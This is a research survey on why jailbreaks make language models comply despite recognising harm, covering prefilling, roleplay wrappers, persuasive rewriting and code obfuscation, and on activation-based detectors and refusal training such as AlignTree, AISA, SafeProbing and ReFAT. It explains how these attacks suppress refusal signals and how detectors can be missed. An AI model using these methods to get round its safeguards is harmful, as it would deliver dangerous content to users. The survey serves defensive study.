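The reply inversion test distinguishes a direction that changes the model's judgement of harm from one that mainly promotes words of refusal. The researchers placed a request in a longer prompt that told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "No", a word normally associated with refusing, then means that the request is harmless. For a harmless request, the first direction should turn "No" into "Certainly", while the second should leave "No" in place.

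Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb.

| Request | Unsteered answer | Steering along harmfulness | Steering along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since an intervention with no effect would also leave "No" unchanged. In the bomb example, the same direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" means that making a bomb is harmless. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". The harmfulness direction doesn't simply promote agreeable words either, because it makes the model refuse when the prompt is an ordinary instruction.

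A reader of the researchers' post about the work questioned how the inversion test used the word "refusal". In the ordinary steering experiments, refusal meant a reply containing a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but in the inversion test it meant answering "No". A model that answers "No" is still answering the question rather than declining to. The reader argued that the result might undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal.

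The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is to bring out words that mean refusal, and that the context determines which words. This may be shallower than "true refusal", and they thought it an open question whether models represent the idea of declining or only learn to produce the words. They said that when the prompt doesn't prescribe the two answers, steering along the refusal direction sometimes makes the model ignore the question and decline, and sometimes makes it answer with something like "No".

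The objection is therefore more about what the refusal direction is called than about whether the two directions differ. It also fits the evidence that safety tuning mostly teaches models how to begin a refusal. A defender can still use a direction that promotes words of refusal to stop harmful answers, but it is a less direct measure of whether the request was harmful.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied by category of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed, but their internal representations of the instructions' harmfulness barely did. They suggest that fine-tuning on one kind of harm can weaken refusal of others because it acts on the shared refusal signal and leaves the separate representations of harm in place.

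### Compliance after a prefilled opening

A model's harm signal can stay strong even when prefilling makes the model comply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on each of four small models to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions. Each probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt and produced a score between 0 and 1. Kwon then prefilled the models' replies with a few compliant words.

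| Model | Refusal, no attack | Refusal, prefilled reply | Harm score of prompts the model complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless prompts scored 0.055 on average, and harmful prompts that the model refused without the attack scored 0.966. The prompts it complied with under attack therefore looked no less harmful than the ones it would normally refuse. Most of the new replies did comply with the request. In a sample of 50, Kwon found that 48 contained no refusal phrase and that 45 of those gave coherent harmful content. The results were similar on Phi-3-medium, a larger model with 14 billion parameters. Refusal fell from 100% to 15%, and the prompts it complied with scored 0.96.

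Prefilling adds words after the prompt, so the activations for the prompt are identical with and without the attack. As Kwon points out, the model's architecture therefore guarantees that the signal stays intact, and no experiment was needed to establish this. The experiment does show that the signal was strong on these prompts in the first place, so a failure to recognise harm can't explain the compliance.

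Kwon's probe may also partly measure whether the model will refuse, rather than only whether the prompt is harmful. It reads the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow the refusal decision, and it was trained on harmful prompts that most of the models refused. It doesn't seem to measure only refusal, since Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of a set of harmless but alarming questions to which the probe gave an average score of 0.23. The probe helps a defender against prefilling in either case, because the harm and refusal signals both form before the attack begins.

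Kwon also tried a weaker opening to test whether the harm signal affects behaviour. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and complied with the other 29. The refused prompts tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer, while prompt length and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal. The sample is small, but the results suggest that recognising harm still makes the model more likely to refuse, and that a strong opening overrides this effect.

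Kwon then tested how the opening does this. The compliant words might switch off a mechanism that safety tuning created, or the model might be continuing the text it has been given, as it learned to do in pretraining. Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words, and the refusal rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead, the rate was about 1%.

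That result alone fits both explanations. Kwon therefore repeated the test on the base version of the model, which had no safety-tuned mechanism for the prefilled opening to switch off. Blocking attention to the opening reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. The opening affected models without safety tuning about as much as those with it, which suggests that ordinary continuation is the main mechanism.

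Safety tuning did affect what happened when attention to the opening was blocked. The tuned model tended to fall back on refusing, whereas the base model's text deteriorated. Blocking made compliant words less likely, and the share of that lost probability that moved to refusal words was about eight times as large in the tuned model as in the base model. But most of the tuned model's refusals did not return, so attention to the opening explains only part of the compliance. In the tuned 7-billion-parameter model, blocking attention reduced harmful content without clearly restoring refusals.

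If prefilling works mainly through ordinary continuation, better recognition of harm would not by itself stop it. The model already detects the harm, but the few prefilled words of compliance then determine how the reply continues. A defence would have to act on the earlier signal, for example by checking the prompt before the reply starts. Prefilling does not affect existing filters that read only the user's input.

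### Where roleplay breaks the link

Prefilling leaves the prompt unchanged, but most jailbreaks rewrite it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions without disguising it. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests without these wrappers, depending on the model and the set of requests. When the requests were wrapped, refusal rates averaged over four wrappers fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

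For every harmful request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, and placed both in the same wrapper. A wrapper can change a model's activations whatever request it contains, so they used the same one for both. Subtracting the activations for the harmless request from those for the harmful one then left mostly what distinguished the two requests.

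They took this difference at two places: over the tokens of the request itself, and over the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Let $r$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without a wrapper and $\delta$ the same difference with one. The measure of how much survives is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the wrapper left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. For example, if $r$ is (3, 4) and $\delta$ is (1, 0), then $\rho$ is 3/25, or 0.12.

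The researchers compared three models in which the wrappers removed some refusals but not others. For requests that the models stopped refusing, 0.75 to 0.80 of the original difference remained at the request in the later layers, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the start of the assistant's turn. For requests that the models still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at the start of the assistant's turn. The wrappers therefore weakened the signal there even when the models still refused, but weakened it more when they stopped refusing.

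Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at the tokens of the request, but less of that distinction reaches the tokens from which it begins its answer. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal decision in that same part of the prompt.

As with prefilling, part of the difference follows from the order of the text. The wrapper's closing instructions come after the request, so they can change the activations at the start of the assistant's turn but not those at the request. The persona comes earlier and can affect both. The strong signal at the request therefore shows that the persona and the opening of the scenario did not erase it, but does not test the closing instructions. The unwrapped prompts for Llama and Qwen also contained a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked, which complicates the comparison.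 Gemma, whose prompts had no system message in either case, showed the same pattern, with 0.80 surviving at the request and 0.11 at the start of the assistant's turn.

The researchers tested whether the weakened signal matters by adding the missing difference back at the start of the assistant's turn. With the best settings, the models again refused every request that the wrapper had stopped them from refusing. Removing the signal from unwrapped harmful prompts eliminated up to 96.8% of refusals. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they had used to derive them.

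In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, using separate requests, Chowdhury and colleagues took the outputs of three attention heads in one layer from a run without the scenario and inserted them into a run with it, again only at the start of the assistant's turn. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points, and random groups of heads did not reproduce the effect. The computation at these few tokens therefore influences whether the model refuses. The researchers don't claim to have traced a complete path from the harm signal at the request to the refusal. Some related interventions also made models refuse many harmless requests.

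### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks can reduce a model's recognition of harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared activations across many types of jailbreak and found that effective ones noticeably lowered the model's perception of harm. They measured this by the similarity between a prompt's activation at the end of the instruction and a vector representing harmfulness. They also found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks made quite different classes less effective, so they suggested that many jailbreaks share a mechanism.

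This evidence doesn't establish that a weaker harm signal causes compliance. The size of the reduction varied with the model and the type of jailbreak, and Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between that size and how often a jailbreak succeeded. If suppressing the harm signal were the main mechanism, the jailbreaks that suppressed it most should generally have succeeded most often. Still, a weaker signal is harder to detect, whether or not it explains the compliance.

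Jailbreaks also differ in how they affect the signals. Chua and colleagues took one example from each of three types of attack and measured both directions in the prompt.

| Attack type | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | intact | suppressed |
| Persuasive rewriting | reversed | active |
| Obfuscation in code | suppressed | suppressed |

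Persona framing produces the pattern that Zhao and colleagues described. Persuasive rewriting produces nearly the opposite pattern, and code obfuscation makes a harmful prompt look much like a harmless one. With persona framing and persuasive rewriting, both signals recover strongly once the model is writing its answer, but a defence that reads only the prompt would run too early to use them.

The results of Mishra and colleagues are also a reason not to rely on models recognising harm in persuasive prompts. Using the same harmfulness score as Zhao and colleagues, they compared plain harmful requests with versions that presented the request as legitimate. In all 15 models, the score was worse at distinguishing the persuasive versions from harmless prompts, with AUROC falling by 0.10 to 0.37.

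The researchers also showed that a probe can suggest a model still recognises harm when it does not. They trained a more elaborate probe on 4,000 labelled prompts and set its threshold using ordinary harmless requests. It flagged 72% of the persuasive prompts and 79% of the jailbreak-wrapped prompts that models had answered, but also 35% of harmless prompts that the researchers had reworded to sound alarming or placed in similar jailbreak wrappers. Some of the apparent recognition was therefore a response to the wording or the wrapper. A fair test needs to include harmless requests with the same kind of wording or wrappers, as the roleplay study did.

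Some of the remaining disagreement may come from where the studies measured the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues measured it at the harmful request inside the wrapper, whereas Ball and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues measured it at the end of the user's message, after the wrapper had had its full effect. A model could register harm at the request but carry less of that information forward to the end of the message. If so, measuring at the request would recover more of it, but in a real jailbreak the defender isn't told which words are the request.

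The case for recognition is therefore strongest for prefilling, which can't alter the signal in the prompt. The case is also good for persona framing that leaves the harmful request in plain words, where separate studies find the signal largely intact and the loss closer to the start of the reply. Persuasive rewriting often weakens the signal and sometimes reverses it, so a defender can't rely on the signal there. In the code-based attack that Chua and colleagues tested, little of the signal remained in the prompt. The evidence on optimised suffixes is less clear. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined suppressed the refusal direction, but this doesn't show whether the model still recognised the harm. Kwon places suffixes among the attacks that weaken or displace the harm signal.

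## Detecting jailbreaks from a model's own activations

If a model's activations still indicate harm while it complies with a jailbreak, outside code can read that signal and act on it. Several teams have built detectors that do this without changing the weights of the model that answers users. Most of these detectors read values the model already computes, so they don't need a second model as a filter. They differ in which signal they read, how many examples they need to interpret it, and what happens after a jailbreak is flagged.

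### Distance from known harmful prompts

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, uses their harmfulness belief to flag prompts whose activations at the end of the instruction lie nearer to the harmful average than to the harmless average. Setting it up requires averaging activations over a set of labelled prompts. For flagged prompts, Zhao and colleagues suggest an action such as cutting off the model's response.

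They also propose the guard as a remedy for over-refusal, because it can recognise a harmless request that the model refuses. But the operator would still need some way to override the refusal to get an answer.

On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. Every prompt in that test was harmful, so the results don't measure false positives. They can still be consistent with Mishra and colleagues' finding that persuasive wording weakens the same score, because a weakened score may leave most prompts closer to the harmful average, and Latent Guard did miss a quarter of them.

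Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes the harmfulness signal, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the guard also resists this kind of attack. This matters most when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, where it can keep the guard running.

### Refusal words in the middle layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks in the model's activations for a tendency to refuse rather than a judgement of harm. It is designed for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Attackers can put a harmful request into the image, where safety tuning on text may not cover it.

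HiddenDetect takes the matrix that turns a model's final activation into scores for possible next tokens and applies it to the activation at the last position in every layer, which shows what words the model would favour if it stopped there. The researchers then compare those scores with a refusal vector $r$, which has a 1 for each of about 20 words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately", and a 0 for every other token. They collected the words from the model's answers to harmful image prompts and added more from the top five tokens at each layer. With $h_l$ for the vocabulary scores at layer $l$, the score of that layer is

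$$F_l = \cos(h_l, r)$$

For example, if the vocabulary has four tokens, "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "the", then $r = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. A layer with scores of (2, 1, 2, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $r$, and one with scores of (0, 1, 2, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.24.

Only some layers are useful for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. To choose them, Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe prompts through the model, subtracted the average safe score from the average unsafe score at each layer, and kept the range of layers where this gap exceeded the gap at the last layer. In one 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the range was layers 16 to 29. The final score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across the range. For example, if three layers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the area is 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75. HiddenDetect flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold but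 takes no further action.

The choice of layers made a large difference. On harmful requests written into images, AUROC was 0.83 with the selected range, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 (chance level) with only the layers outside that range. Refusal words peaked in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

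HiddenDetect's average AUROC over four test sets was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL, compared with 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72 for the best competing method. Its scores varied widely between test sets. On one set of image attacks, it scored between 0.91 and nearly 1.00, but the safe examples there were ordinary questions about pictures, which differ from the attacks in topic as well as harm. On XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, it scored between 0.76 and 0.87. AUROC also doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch at a false alarm rate that users could tolerate.

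### Combining the refusal direction with other signals

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) starts from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues and adds a second kind of evidence. If harmful prompts form a curved or scattered region, a projection onto a single line will miss some of them.

For a model with $L$ layers, AlignTree projects each layer's activation at the last token onto the refusal direction, which gives $L$ numbers. It gets another $L/2$ numbers from support vector machines, classifiers that here can learn a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. AlignTree trains one for each layer at each of eight token positions, the first three and last five of the prompt, and keeps the most accurate $L/2$. Each one outputs a probability that the prompt is harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this means training 256 classifiers and keeping 16, for a total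 of 48 numbers per prompt. A random forest of 50 small decision trees combines these numbers into one score. AlignTree rejects prompts that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

To set the threshold, Goren and colleagues maximise a weighted combination of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that get flagged):

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

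A small $\beta$ favours precision. A detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 scores 0.93, while one with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.95 scores 0.80. AlignTree therefore accepts missed attacks to avoid false alarms.

The table gives attack success rates without a defence and with AlignTree.

| Attacks | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 91% → 4% | 9% → 5% | 24% → 10% |
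| Commands to ignore earlier instructions | 50% → 41% | 43% → 18% | 50% → 40% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 51% → 6% | 14% → 9% | 36% → 10% |
| Prompts evolved by a search algorithm | 48% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 1% |

The random forest was trained on other examples of the last two attack types, so only the first two rows test it on unfamiliar attacks. In those rows, AlignTree stopped most malware requests, but on two of the three models it let through most of the commands to ignore instructions.

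AlignTree added almost no refusals on four sets of everyday and science questions. Qwen and Gemma refused none of them, and Llama refused at most 5% of any set, no more than it did without the defence. However, these questions are easy cases, and XSTest, which contains harder harmless prompts, was part of the training data rather than the test data.

Tests with parts of the system removed show that the refusal direction alone can contribute little. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a forest that used only the refusal projections left the success rate of malware requests at 89%, almost the same as with no defence. Adding linear classifiers lowered it to 61%, and adding curved ones lowered it to 4%. But curved boundaries do not always help. On Gemma, the linear version did better than the full system (8% against 10% on malware requests, and 29% against 40% on commands to ignore instructions). Goren and colleagues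 attribute the refusal projections' inconsistency to differences in how well the developers had aligned each model.

AlignTree is also faster than two other defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 34 seconds to process 100 of the prompts that command the model to ignore instructions. Asking the model to judge its own response took 95 seconds, and a defence that answers many altered copies of each prompt took 383 seconds. AlignTree probably saves some of this time because the model writes no answer to blocked prompts. Goren and colleagues call the extra time over an undefended model negligible in their results but non-negligible in their conclusion.

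### A risk score that changes the output

*AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) uses its score to make refusal more or less likely depending on how suspicious the prompt is, rather than either blocking or allowing it.

Song and colleagues began with an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B, which its makers had fine-tuned to be as helpful as possible without safety constraints. On two sets of harmful prompts, a judge still rated over 45% of its answers as refusals or only slightly helpful. The researchers take this as a sign of safety awareness that may date from pretraining. They then trained linear probes at 15 places in every layer to find where the model best distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. Probes at most places worked reasonably well. The best probes read the outputs of individual attention heads, which each copy a different kind of information between tokens, but probes on many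 other heads were nearly useless.

AISA therefore selects heads by their accuracy. Each head's output $a_i$ at the last template token, a list of 128 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, goes into its own probe with weights $w_i$ and offset $b_i$. The risk score $q$ is the average over the best 16 heads:

$$p_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot a_i + b_i), \qquad q = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The selected probes have only $16 \times 128 = 2{,}048$ weights, plus the offsets. Song and colleagues trained them on about 8,000 prompts, including nine types of automated jailbreak, and used another 3,000 for validation.

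Below a score of 0.4, the model writes normally. From 0.85 upwards, AISA forces a fixed refusal. In between, it moves the scores $\ell$ that the model gives to possible next tokens towards the scores $c$ of a refusal, by a fraction $\lambda$ that grows with the risk:

$$\ell' = \ell + \lambda(q)\,(c - \ell)$$

Suppose the model gives "Sure" a score of 4 and "I", the start of a refusal, a score of 2. The target scores are 0 and 8, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The new scores are $4 + 0.25 \times (0 - 4) = 3$ and $2 + 0.25 \times (8 - 2) = 3.5$, so the refusal becomes the more likely opening. AISA changes only the output, not the activations. For prompts in the middle range, it also follows several candidate continuations at once to keep the text fluent, which adds some computation.

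AISA's score from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.919 accuracy across 13 datasets, compared with 0.920 for GPT-5-mini used as a detector. Five of the datasets came from the same collection as the training prompts, and one of those five combines the other four. On the eight independent datasets, the averages were still close, at 0.931 and 0.940. AISA did worst on AEGIS-2, a general safety dataset, where it scored 0.722 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.799.

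The evaluation covered 12 models from 7 to 20 billion parameters. For the complete defence, Song and colleagues report how much harmful help the answers gave, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5, instead of attack success rates. For an uncensored Mistral 7B model, AISA lowered the average score from 3.47 to 1.01 on one set of plain harmful requests, but only from 2.66 to 1.54 on the mixed set that included many jailbreaks. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests hardly changed.

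Over-refusal depended largely on the thresholds. With the settings above, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Lowering the first threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 raised that to 47 and made the model's answers slightly less harmful.

Song and colleagues compared the probe weights across standard, safety-tuned, uncensored and deliberately malicious versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and found many cosines above 0.265. Random vectors of 128 numbers would rarely reach that level, since it is three times their typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{128}$. The signal evidently survives different kinds of fine-tuning. But the probes all learned from the same prompts, so their similarity can't show whether they respond to harm or to wording that harmful prompts share. The evaluation also assumes that attackers don't know AISA is running.

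### Checking the reply while the model writes it

Chua and colleagues found that when a jailbreak weakens signals in the prompt, those signals can recover during the reply. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Latent Guard, use the reply to detect jailbreaks. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a disclaimer.

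Their method, SafeProbing, checks how ready the model is to write such a disclaimer. At random points in the reply, outside code temporarily appends "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical". The signal is the average negative log-probability of the $n$ tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$ in that continuation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid \text{conversation so far}, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

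A low value of $\mathcal{L}$ means the disclaimer fits. If $\mathcal{L}$ falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token ($e^{-2}$), SafeProbing stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. It uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, though both come from the same computation.

Detection depends heavily on when the check is made. In one harmful reply, the value was 4.37 after the introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 in the harmful passages, and rose to 5.29 after a closing sentence about protecting people, so a check at the end would have missed the harm. Against one automated attack that builds a library of strategies, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers 26.7% of the time with no defence and 28.8% with a single check at the end. Checking at 5% of the tokens raised this to 93.1%, and checking at 20% raised it to 96.0%.

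The main version of SafeProbing uses a copy of the model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples so that harmful text makes the disclaimer more likely and harmless text makes it less likely. The copy runs the checks while the original writes the reply. Across seven types of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 69% to 5% for Qwen and from 88% to 2% for Mistral 7B.

The untrained version also uses the original model for the checks, so it tests more directly whether the signal is already there. Averaged over three attacks, its attack success rate was 10% on Qwen and 13% on Mistral, compared with 7% and 2% for the trained version. It refused 23 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts on Qwen and 17 on Mistral, compared with 18 and 11 for the trained version. On Qwen, a looser threshold could match the trained version's attack success rate, but 38 of the safe prompts were then refused.

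Other models were harder to defend without training. In a smaller test, an attack that disguises the request still succeeded 52% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 50% on Qwen3-8B and 45% on GLM-4-9B. Training reduced these rates to 25%, 31% and 39%, so even the trained signal was unreliable against that attack.

Checking 5% of the tokens made replies take 1.12 times as long, and checking 20% made them take 1.48 times as long. The check can only react to text the model has already written, so an interface that displays replies word by word might show some harmful text before the refusal.

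### Disturbing the prompt until the model refuses

In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) detect jailbreaks without trying to interpret the model's internal state. They note that automated attacks usually revise a prompt many times before one version succeeds, which suggests that most similar prompts fail. A small random change to a successful jailbreak should therefore often make the model refuse it, while a harmless prompt isn't close to any prompt the model refuses.

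The detector adds noise to a token's embedding, usually changing just one number, and lets the model respond. If the model refuses in any of a limited number of attempts, the detector classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak and rejects it. Very strong noise produces gibberish. At lower strengths, refusals and normal answers alternate unpredictably, so no single strength works for every prompt and the detector has to search for a suitable one each time.

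To shorten the search, Lin and colleagues examined about 1,000 cases in which noise had restored a refusal. The altered embeddings were often close to one of a few vocabulary tokens, such as "aquarium" in Qwen2.5. The detector first tries steps towards these anchor tokens and then switches to random strengths. Noise in deeper layers rarely restored a refusal.

Of the five attacks tested, the one that builds up a library of strategies was the hardest to stop. Re-triggering reduced its success rate from 75% to 26% on Vicuna-13B, from 31% to 10% on Llama-2 7B and from 60% to 29% on Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced the success rates of optimised suffixes and persuasive rewriting to between 0% and 4% on all three models. When Lin and colleagues ran the strategy-building attack directly against the defended models, its success rate rose to 33% on Vicuna, 17% on Llama-2 and 30% on Qwen. That attack could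 respond to the defence's decisions, but an attack designed to withstand the noise would be a harder test.

On two sets of ordinary instructions, the false-positive rate was 0% to 2%. Neither set focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the prompts most likely to bring the model close to refusing.

The search usually takes longer on harmless prompts than on the jailbreaks it detects. Detected jailbreaks took an average of 3 attempts on Llama-2, 11 on Vicuna and 18 on Qwen. A harmless prompt normally takes every allowed attempt, because the search stops early only when it finds a refusal. With a limit of 50 attempts, most ordinary users would wait for the model to begin up to 50 extra replies. AlignTree, by contrast, saves time on the prompts it blocks and adds only a small calculation to the rest.

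Unlike activation-based detectors, re-triggering can work on a model whose internals the defender can't see. Lin and colleagues found disturbances on an open model, converted them into word changes and sent the altered prompts to closed models. With many altered versions of each prompt, they detected 56% of the strongest jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5.

### What "without extra training" means for each method

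None of these methods changes the answering model's weights, but they need very different amounts of outside data and fitting. The table lists them roughly from least to most.

| Method | Examples needed | What the researchers choose or fit |
|---|---|---|
| SafeProbing, untrained | none for fitting, some to set the threshold | a disclaimer and a threshold |
| HiddenDetect | 12 labelled prompts, plus harmful prompts to collect refusal words | a word list, a range of layers and a threshold |
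| Re-triggering | 30 successful jailbreaks | anchor tokens and a search budget |
| Latent Guard | labelled harmful and harmless prompts | average activations |
| SafeProbing, trained | about 1,000 | a fine-tuned copy of the model |
| AISA | about 11,000 labelled prompts | a linear probe for each attention head, a selection of 16 and two thresholds |
| AlignTree | harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts from ten sources | a refusal direction, eight curved classifiers per layer, a random forest and a threshold |

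For the first four methods, "without extra training" means that nobody runs an optimiser on the model or a classifier. Jiang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect as working without supervision, but they sorted 12 prompts into safe and unsafe and picked out the refusal words. Re-triggering needs no harmless examples for its setup, but each of the 30 jailbreaks took about an hour of GPU time. Its search budget also acts as a threshold, since more attempts make the detector more likely both to catch a jailbreak and to flag a harmless prompt.

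AISA and AlignTree leave the language model itself unchanged, but both train classifiers, and developers have to repeat that work for each new model. The training labels also determine what such a classifier learns. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a classifier trained on activations to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. It could partly do this by recognising the form of a jailbreak, without detecting whether the request inside is harmful.

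Song and colleagues tested how much the training examples matter by training AISA and several other detectors on two datasets. Every detector did better with the team's own collection of about 14,000 prompts than with AEGIS-2, which has about 33,000. The team attributes half of AISA's success to its collection.

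## The view that recognition must be tied to refusal by training

A detector acts on a model's harm signal from outside the model. Researchers who hold the second view want to train the model itself to refuse when that signal is present, and they argue that ordinary safety tuning doesn't reliably do this. Their best evidence is prefilling and persona framing, which can get an answer from the model even when the prompt still produces a strong harm signal.

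A model can also have a strong refusal signal at the start of its reply and still write harmful text. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples and measured the probability that it would open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. For 68 requests this probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet the model wrote harmful text in response to 52 of them. The harmful fine-tuning makes this an extreme case.

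Researchers have tried to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing in two ways. ReFAT and DeepRefusal suppress a model's refusal signal during training and train the model to refuse anyway. HARC trains a model to activate its harmfulness and refusal directions together.

### What jailbreaks do to the refusal signal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) begin their case for ReFAT by measuring how jailbreaks change a model's activations. They ran four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using 400 harmful requests. For the jailbreaks that worked, they subtracted the activations for the original requests from those for the jailbreak versions and averaged the differences. All four attacks moved the activations away from refusal, with a cosine similarity well above that of a control based on randomly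 divided prompts.

They then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the refusal component at its average level for the original requests. Restoring the signal in this way stopped most of the attacks, but that doesn't show that they work only by weakening it, since adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything. The intervention hardly changed the models' scores on two tests of general ability, though Yu and colleagues didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. They also read the activations at the last token of the user's turn, so their "refusal feature" may partly represent harm.

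### ReFAT: refusing without the usual signal

Adversarial training normally means searching for attacks that work and training the model to resist them. The search is expensive. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a direct intervention: on half of the harmful training examples, they remove the refusal component from the activations and train the model to refuse regardless. If $H$ stands for the normal activations and $H^-$ for the activations without that component, the loss is

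$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log f(y \mid x, H^-)\right] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log f(y \mid x, H)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\log f(y \mid x, H)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the probability the model gives to the sample reply $y$, which is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones, and $p$ is 0.5. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 normally but 0.2 without the signal, the two loss terms for harmful requests are $0.5 \times 0.11$ and $0.5 \times 1.61$, so nearly all the loss on these requests comes from the case where the signal is missing.

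The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This adds about half a forward pass per training step. The two rival methods, which search for harmful changes to the activations or embeddings, need 11 forward and 11 backward passes. After training, the model runs normally, with the refusal direction left in place.

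The table shows attack success rates before and after ReFAT.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 27% → 13% | 64% → 17% | 61% → 12% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 30% → 12% | 70% → 22% | 38% → 9% |
| Prompts evolved by a search algorithm | 2% → 1% | 77% → 29% | 13% → 7% |
| Human-written templates | 7% → 6% | 73% → 7% | 26% → 10% |
| Direct suppression of the refusal signal | 53% → 10% | 86% → 21% | 93% → 19% |

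A control run supports the idea behind the method. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the same data without suppressing the signal, suffix attacks still succeeded 28% of the time and rewriting attacks 29%, almost the same as before. On this model, then, more examples of refusal didn't help against those attacks, but training it to refuse without the usual signal did. The remaining failures on Llama often involved suffixes that pushed it into another language or into slang, where the refusal direction may be a poor guide because it was computed from ordinary English instructions.

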